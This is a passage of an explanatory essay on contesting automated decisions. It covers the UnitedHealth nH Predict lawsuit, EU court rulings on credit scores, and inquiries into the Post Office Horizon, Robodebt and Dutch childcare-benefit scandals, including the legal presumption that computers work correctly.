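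The complaint accuses the insurer of using a model that it knows "has a 90% error rate" (quoted in Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint says that about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Because the other 9,980 denials were not appealed, anywhere from 18 to 9,998 of the total could have been wrong.

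Even a reliable figure for wrong denials would not be the program's error rate, because nH Predict estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay. Measuring its errors would require comparing the projected stays with the stays patients needed, including patients who were never denied.

The inspector general's figures do not fill this gap, because they concern denials of admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued, but UnitedHealth states that naviHealth's staff stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023.

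UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that uses experience with similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and what help they will need at home. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, use it to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. They can approve further care but can't refuse it. When in doubt, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who decide from the patient's records and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict.

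The program could influence denials even if this account is accurate. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, and the program projects a stay of 14 days for one and 25 for the other. If the coordinators schedule their reviews for those days, the first patient could lose coverage on day 14, while nobody would question the second patient's coverage until day 25. This could happen even if the doctor who signs the denial never saw the projection. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to choose the review dates, so whether this happens depends on how often they depart from the program's estimate.

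Staff reportedly had a target that gave them a reason to stay close to the estimate. HEALTH CARE un-covered writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected number of days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, a coordinator who allowed one patient five extra days would have to make up for them with shorter stays for other patients. Her agreement with the projection would then be poor evidence that she trusted it.

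A Senate investigation reached a similar, though cautiously worded, conclusion about the industry. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) recall that each insurer insisted only people could issue final denials, but the subcommittee documented ways in which employees "may have been pressured" to follow the software's recommendations.

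### What the court has decided so far

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue and excused the plaintiffs from the usual requirement to finish Medicare's appeals process before suing. That process has several levels, and a patient who is paying for a nursing facility can run out of money before reaching the last one. He made no finding about how UnitedHealth had used nH Predict.

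The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. This is narrower than whether people trusted the software too much. A doctor who glanced at a projection and signed every denial would be relying on the software completely, but UnitedHealth could still argue that a physician had decided. The court doesn't have to establish whether the program was accurate or whether any particular patient needed more care.

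The plaintiffs then had to fight for the evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted some of their requests and refused others:

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The program's source code, rules and data, and the medical guidelines behind it |
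| Projected savings on care after hospital stays from buying naviHealth | The profits and value of its businesses in general |
| Performance standards, pay and discipline for coordinators and doctors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

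UnitedHealth had argued that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care, but the court considered the targets directly relevant. These records are probably more useful than the source code for studying over-trust, because they may show what happened to employees who disagreed with the projection. But without the data, the plaintiffs will find it hard to work out how often disagreeing would have been right.

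In the order, the judge also noted that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase made the earlier records relevant, but it doesn't establish that the program was the cause, because naviHealth brought new staff and procedures at the same time. The judge deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

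By late 2026 the case was still far from a trial. The plaintiffs say their premiums were too high because they paid for a human review they did not get, and they want compensation (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

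The court has not yet decided whether the families may sue on behalf of other patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the families' request to do so and a trial-ready date of about December 2027, but in September Elkins asked both sides to propose later dates. A patient whose coverage is about to end can't wait four years to find out how the software influenced the decision.

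### European rights to challenge a score

UnitedHealth's policyholders could sue over a promise in their contracts. People in the EU can rely on the GDPR's rights against solely automated decisions, and two recent judgments have made those rights harder to avoid.

The first was the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down a woman with a poor rating from SCHUFA, a credit-rating company, and she asked SCHUFA about it. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied scores to lenders. A lender usually can't explain a score it has bought, so the applicant could have found that nobody owed her an explanation.

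In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

An applicant would struggle to prove how heavily the lender relied on her score, because she knows only about her own refusal and not whether the lender refuses 97 or 60 of every 100 people with similar scores. The Court also did not say what percentage would be enough. A lender might even escape the rule by having its staff depart from the score more often, whether or not this improves their decisions.

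The second judgment, in February 2025, concerned the Austrian branch of the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile-phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

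Suppose she learns that she would have passed without an unpaid electricity bill. If she has a receipt for the bill, she can show that the input was wrong. But if the explanation is that she moved house three times in two years, and that is true, she can only object that this seems unfair. To show that the system gives too much weight to moving house, she would need to know how thousands of other customers had paid their bills. So this kind of explanation helps her correct a wrong record more than it helps her challenge a poor model.

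The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The authority or court decides whether the applicant may see the material, and it may decide that she may not. Member states may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

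An explanation doesn't guarantee a better second decision. An employee who reconsiders the case with only the same score will probably confirm the original decision. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the GDPR does not require companies to publish how many people contest automated decisions or how many succeed.

### Getting reversals to the people who run the system

California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* reports that, since January 2026, US insurers have had to give specific reasons when they deny prior authorisation and post their denial, appeal and overturn rates online each year. Specific reasons should help patients appeal, but a reason such as "no longer needs daily nursing" doesn't show whether a doctor or a program first suggested it. According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, Medicare's rules provide for patients whose nursing stay is ending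 to get a short notice first, and a detailed explanation only if they appeal. They therefore have to decide whether to challenge the decision before they learn the full reasons for it.

The published rates are too broad to show where a fault lies. The HHS inspector general's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommends that Medicare's administrators collect data on every request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled it. The administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and the report's web page still lists it as unimplemented. According to KFF, the administrators began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detailed figures and expect to require them from 2027, but the results will take several years to appear.

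Insurers can learn from their own appeals without waiting for the government. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6 per cent of nursing-facility requests in 2022 and 12.9 per cent in June 2024, by which time it was reversing almost every denial that anyone appealed. If it had used those reversals to correct its first decisions, its denial rate should probably have fallen, unless the main problem was missing paperwork. In their letter, the senators also ask how many patients won an appeal and were then denied the same or similar care again. A high number would suggest that successful appeals weren't changing later decisions about the same person. In Australia, tribunals ruled against debts from the Robodebt welfare scheme for years, but the scheme continued.

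Each reversal is a reason for the office to look for similar cases. If three parents win their appeals because the software confused two schools with the same name, the office can search its records for every family with a report from either school. Most of those families will not have appealed. The office can also check whether those families' caseworkers noticed the confusion, and add the same error to its next test with planted errors.

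Information from appeals can also be misused. According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, the Senate's 2024 report discussed a proposed machine-learning tool for flagging likely appeals, which the company says is unrelated to the lawsuit. An insurer could use such a tool to find doubtful denials and recheck them, or to be careful only with people likely to appeal.

Suppose the insurer with 100 denials could predict exactly which ten people would appeal. It rechecks their requests before sending the letters and approves the eight whose appeals would have succeeded. It now issues 92 denials, receives two appeals and reverses neither. Its overturn rate has fallen from 80 per cent to zero, but the 90 people who would never have appealed are no better off.

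## Inquiries into failures that lasted for years

An appeal can correct one decision and leave the same error in thousands of others. In Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, public bodies kept demanding money that people did not owe, years after the first of those people had proved their case. Official inquiries later obtained emails, legal advice and meeting notes that people who appeal would not normally see. Inquiries can often use such records to establish who was warned and what they did about it.

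These affairs offer lessons for AI about how an organisation treats complaints about a computer's output, who can get at the evidence, and who has to prove what, although the affairs themselves are mostly not about AI. The British Post Office's Horizon was an accounting system, and Australia's Robodebt was a simple calculation. The Dutch tax authority did use a self-learning risk score, but most of the damage came from rules that officials and judges applied.

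Errors in an AI system might be harder to expose. An engineer can trace a bug in accounting software through its logs, and anyone with a set of payslips can redo the Robodebt calculation, but neither method works for a single risk score. On the other hand, most people expect accounting software to calculate correctly, while they may trust AI less from the start because its makers usually admit that it makes mistakes.

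### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. If Horizon showed more cash than was in the till, Post Office investigators tended to conclude that the sub-postmaster had lost or stolen the money. The Post Office could also prosecute sub-postmasters without involving the police.

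Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors, mainly the Post Office, brought over 900 cases that relied on Horizon data. According to Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, put the number of people wrongly prosecuted and convicted at about 1,000. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* instead reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and 50 to 60 of them were not convicted. Some 236 people went to prison. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through.

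Williams published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It covers the human impact and compensation, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The rest will cover "who knew what and when", according to the inquiry's *End of year newsletter* (2025). Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* put its earliest possible publication date at September 2026. The best evidence so far on who knew what comes from court judgments and from what witnesses told the inquiry.

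Sub-postmasters noticed the errors first. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, which doubled as she followed the instructions. Staff told her and many others that nobody else had this problem. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and in return the Post Office dropped a charge of theft.

Guilty pleas like hers made Horizon look more reliable. A manager who saw that about 19 in 20 prosecutions ended in conviction could take this as proof that the data were sound, even though the data had produced those convictions. The doctors who acted on a meaningless label made much the same mistake.

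As early as 2004, an independent computer expert, Jason Coyne, questioned Horizon in a dispute between the Post Office and Julie Wolstenholme, who had run a branch in Lancashire. Both sides had to use him as their only computer expert. He went through records of her calls to the helpline and concluded that the system had caused most of the problems. The Post Office settled the case on confidential terms, so the next sub-postmaster in trouble knew nothing about his findings.

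The Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000. When the case reached the High Court in 2006, he had no lawyer and could not say what was wrong with Horizon. The judge concluded that the system had been working properly and ordered him to repay the money and pay legal costs of £321,000. The Post Office could then cite the judgment to anyone else who blamed Horizon.

Seema Misra's trial in 2010 came closer to testing Horizon. Her expert described ways it might have gone wrong but lacked the data to show that it had in her branch. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a bug that affected dozens of branches. The jury never heard about the bug and convicted her.

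In the same year, the Post Office's managing director asked a senior manager, Rod Ismay, to write a paper on the challenges to Horizon. Ismay told the inquiry that he had been asked to set out the reasons for confidence in the system, and that he had not investigated the complaints. His paper advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have had to disclose it to defendants and might have had to halt its prosecutions. The Post Office therefore had a reason to avoid investigating Horizon, and each conviction strengthened that reason.

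Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, in 2012. In its interim report a year later, the firm described two bugs that had affected 76 branches but said it had so far found no system-wide problem. The Post Office emphasized the second finding. Within days of the report, a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The public learned of this advice only in 2020.

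In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight and closed its mediation scheme for sub-postmasters. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the head of the Post Office's legal department also sent a threatening letter to the magazine, which had published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009.

### What the group litigation did differently

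More than 500 sub-postmasters then sued the Post Office together. Money from a litigation funder paid for lawyers and a computer expert, again Jason Coyne. They obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. They could also question Fujitsu's staff under oath. A former Fujitsu engineer testified that he and his colleagues had been able to change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

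The judge, Peter Fraser, had to decide whether Horizon was reliable in general, whereas in earlier cases the court had asked whether one person could explain one shortfall. In December 2019, nearly 16 years after Coyne's first report, he ruled that Horizon's bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so. He compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat.

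Few people could have brought a court claim like this one. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting it, Computer Weekly reports, and most of the sub-postmasters' £58 million settlement went on legal fees. Proper compensation came much later, and by the end of September 2026 the government had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

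Over-trust may not be the right name for all of this. Williams concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Payne quotes him as saying that the organisation nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". An investigator who had heard only the official line may well have over-trusted the system, but a manager who knew about the bugs and kept quiet did not, and would have learned nothing from a test with planted errors. Until the rest of the report appears, it is hard to say how many people were in each position.

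### The presumption that the computer was working

Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working properly. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the prosecution had to show that it was, as the legal commentator David Allen Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*. The Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* dates the current presumption to 2000, just as Horizon was reaching the branches.

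Section 69, the repealed rule that the prosecution must vouch for a computer, might not have saved the sub-postmasters, because a template statement could have satisfied it. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working. A Fujitsu employee could have given a similar assurance about Horizon. One did so in the group litigation, in language close to that of section 69, and Fraser found that this wording was standard at Fujitsu.

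The presumption also has a statistical weakness. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and that the software creates a false shortfall in one account in every 10,000. If 50 sub-postmasters a year steal enough to cause a real shortfall, there will be 50 real shortfalls and 52 false ones. The software then causes about half of all shortfalls, even though it is right 99.99 per cent of the time. Courts see only the accounts with shortfalls, so a jury can learn very little about the case in front of it from the fact that computers usually work.

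In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the rule. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* summed up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. In its press release, however, the Ministry blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. This is partly right, since the Post Office already had a duty to disclose what it knew. But the presumption made those failures easier, because prosecutors who don't have to show that a system works have less reason to check, and defendants who have never heard of an error log won't know to request it.

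The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti tried twice to change the rule through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 she proposed Amendment 61, which would have brought back section 69. She withdrew it and in March proposed a more flexible version, Amendment 21. Parallel Parliament has published the debate on the first amendment, as *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, and the text of the second.

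| Rule | Who has to show what |
|---|---|
| Section 69 (1984 to 2000) | The side using the evidence must show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault did not affect the output |
| Current presumption (since 2000) | The other side must first produce evidence of a fault |
| Amendment 21 (withdrawn March 2026) | Nobody has to show anything if the evidence is unchallenged or the court thinks that no reasonable challenge is possible; otherwise the court must be reasonably satisfied that the evidence is reliable |

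The main objection to reform is that it could burden ordinary prosecutions. A harassment case may depend on a few text messages that the defendant doesn't even dispute sending. If the prosecutor had to prove that the phone, the network and the police's extraction software had all worked, the trial could take much longer to prepare. New Law Journal notes that computer evidence is common in rape and fraud prosecutions, so a change could delay many serious cases.

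The argument against the presumption is that defendants cannot inspect the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. In the March debate, reported in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron asked how anyone harmed by a glitch could make their case without such access. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, answered the argument about delay with the government's own research. He said that France, Germany and India all demand more proof that digital evidence is reliable, and that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt.

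Amendment 21 would have answered much of the objection about burden, because nobody would have had to vouch for an undisputed text message. It would have been less help to someone in Castleton's position. He couldn't say what was wrong with Horizon, so a court might have decided that the evidence "cannot reasonably" be challenged and admitted it anyway. The rules of court that the amendment called for would have had to specify how a defendant could see the error logs.

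The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, replied on 10 March that the amendment was "extremely important", but she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how the criminal courts run cases. Arbuthnot had already gathered this from a meeting with her. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, saying that any problems would lie in the detail of the rules. Arbuthnot was willing to give Levitt the benefit of the doubt, but Parallel Parliament records his complaint that her approach left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". The bill became law on 29 April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

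Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, considered a draft. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The minutes of its June meeting do not mention the subject, and *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the part of the rules on hearsay.

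The draft seems narrower than what the peers had wanted. It is meant to make prosecutors comply with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, one on business records and one on machine output that depends on information from a person. The second requires proof that the information the person supplied was accurate. That would help a defendant if a clerk had typed in the wrong amount, but probably not if the software had counted a correct amount twice.

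An AI system can also be wrong while working exactly as designed. For example, a facial-recognition program that returns the closest match in its database can return an innocent man without malfunctioning. Presuming that the program was "working correctly" therefore doesn't help a court judge how likely the match is to be right. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry of Justice that courts are already receiving uncertain outputs from such systems as evidence, and proposed treating software-generated evidence as a separate category.

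American rule-makers have not settled the question either. A proposed federal Rule 707 would have applied the standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the proposal and postponed a decision pending further study.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme popularly called Robodebt, which aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Officials compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further information, the system divided the annual income equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.

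Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office records her annual income as A$26,000. Averaging spreads this evenly at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing, so the agency concludes that she lied and asks for its money back. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but they seldom move on and off benefits, so the scheme applied it to many of the people for whom it was least accurate.

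The scheme also removed most of the human checking. Staff had previously asked employers for payslips when the records didn't match, but now recipients had to find them, sometimes for jobs that had ended years before. The planners expected to apply the process to about 867,000 possible cases, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

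In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who knew from experience how staff used to check such debts, told senior officials that the new process was producing false debts. In a report that April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, criticised how the agency communicated with people but did not declare the debts unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later found that officials had misled his office.

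From 2016, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside the debts of people who appealed, because average income does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. One member, Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal and its predecessor for decades, ruled against the method several times in 2017. The government did not renew his appointment that year.

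These rulings failed to stop the scheme because each decided only the case before it. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so the next recipient could not cite them. The department could have appealed rulings it disagreed with to the second tier, which sat in public, but it never did. Instead, it cancelled the debt in question and continued the scheme. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes's finding that the agency "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An outsider who checked only the agency's response to each ruling would have seen it comply every time.

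Bill Shorten, the Labor minister responsible for the agency after the scheme ended, said in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that earlier Coalition governments had "effectively neutered" the tribunal. Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but the mechanism Holmes describes would have had that effect regardless of intent.

A Federal Court case finally ended the debt-raising practice that the tribunal could not stop. Victoria Legal Aid first brought a challenge for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, but the agency avoided a judgment by recalculating her debt as zero. The lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. While that case was pending, the government asked its Solicitor-General whether the scheme was lawful and was advised that it was not. In November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning, the government announced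 that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. It conceded Amato's case a few days later.

A clerk with payslips for 100 recipients could have found the fault in a week or two. Holmes attributes the delay to officials' eagerness to deliver savings for ministers, little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and "dishonesty and collusion" to keep its lack of a legal basis from coming out. Several of her report's 57 recommendations aim to make departments notice tribunal rulings that raise wider legal questions. It is unclear whether these would have helped in this case, because the department's staff had read the rulings.

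### Dutch judges and an unexplained score

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should examine, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who received a high-scoring file got no explanation of the score. An official who knows only that a file is supposed to be risky may well read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as a sign of fraud.

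The score influenced whom staff investigated, but people chose the penalties. Fraud teams treated all the customers of a suspect childcare agency as likely cheats, whatever their individual scores. The authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a mother who had received €10,000 and could not show that she had paid €500 of her own share had to return the full €10,000.

Parents who went to court mostly lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Lower-court judges saw what this did to families, but acknowledged in a 2021 review of their own conduct that they had kept following the higher court for too long. Parents could take their case to an official, then a district judge, then the Council of State, but all three started from the same reading of the law, so the extra levels of review didn't give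 parents an independent second opinion.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman urged the authority to compensate several hundred parents, and one of its own legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly. Her managers set the memo aside, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020. The affair came to light through the persistence of Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who had been pressing the parents' cases since 2014, and of two members of parliament and a few journalists. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed officials, ministers, judges and parliament itself, and the government resigned a month later.

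### What case reports leave out

Inquiries study disasters, so their reports leave out the organisations that caught similar faults early. Suppose that 100 public bodies install faulty software, 97 of them notice within a few months, and three carry on for years. The inquiries into those three may all find that managers dismissed complaints. But managers at half of the other 97 may have dismissed complaints too, and something else, such as a routine comparison with bank records, caught the fault. Without inquiries into those 97, readers cannot tell which habit made the difference. When Allegheny County found that its child-welfare software had been losing parts of families' records, for example, the result was an academic paper rather than an inquiry.

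The selection also works in the other direction, because nobody investigates an error that stays hidden. Before Horizon, some sub-postmasters used an accounting program called Capture, which also had faults, and people were convicted in the 1990s based on its figures. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who helped bring these cases to light, told the Lords that the Post Office had no information on the system when he first raised them. Without the publicity about Horizon, the people convicted might never have had a hearing. In March 2026, Beamish said, the Post Office was opposing the first of their appeals. The government has since ordered an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

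Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Anyone who reads about Jo Hamilton's call now knows that she was telling the truth, but the person who answered the helpline also heard from people who had miscounted their cash, and probably from a few who had stolen it. This is a fair excuse for the helpline staff but a poor one for the senior managers, who had an expert's findings in 2004 and a barrister's advice in 2013. An inquiry has to distinguish ambiguous warnings from clear ones, using documents that somebody chose to keep and witnesses with reputations to protect. Jane MacLeod, who ran the Post Office's legal department during the group litigation, refused to give oral evidence, and Williams could not compel her because she lives in Australia.
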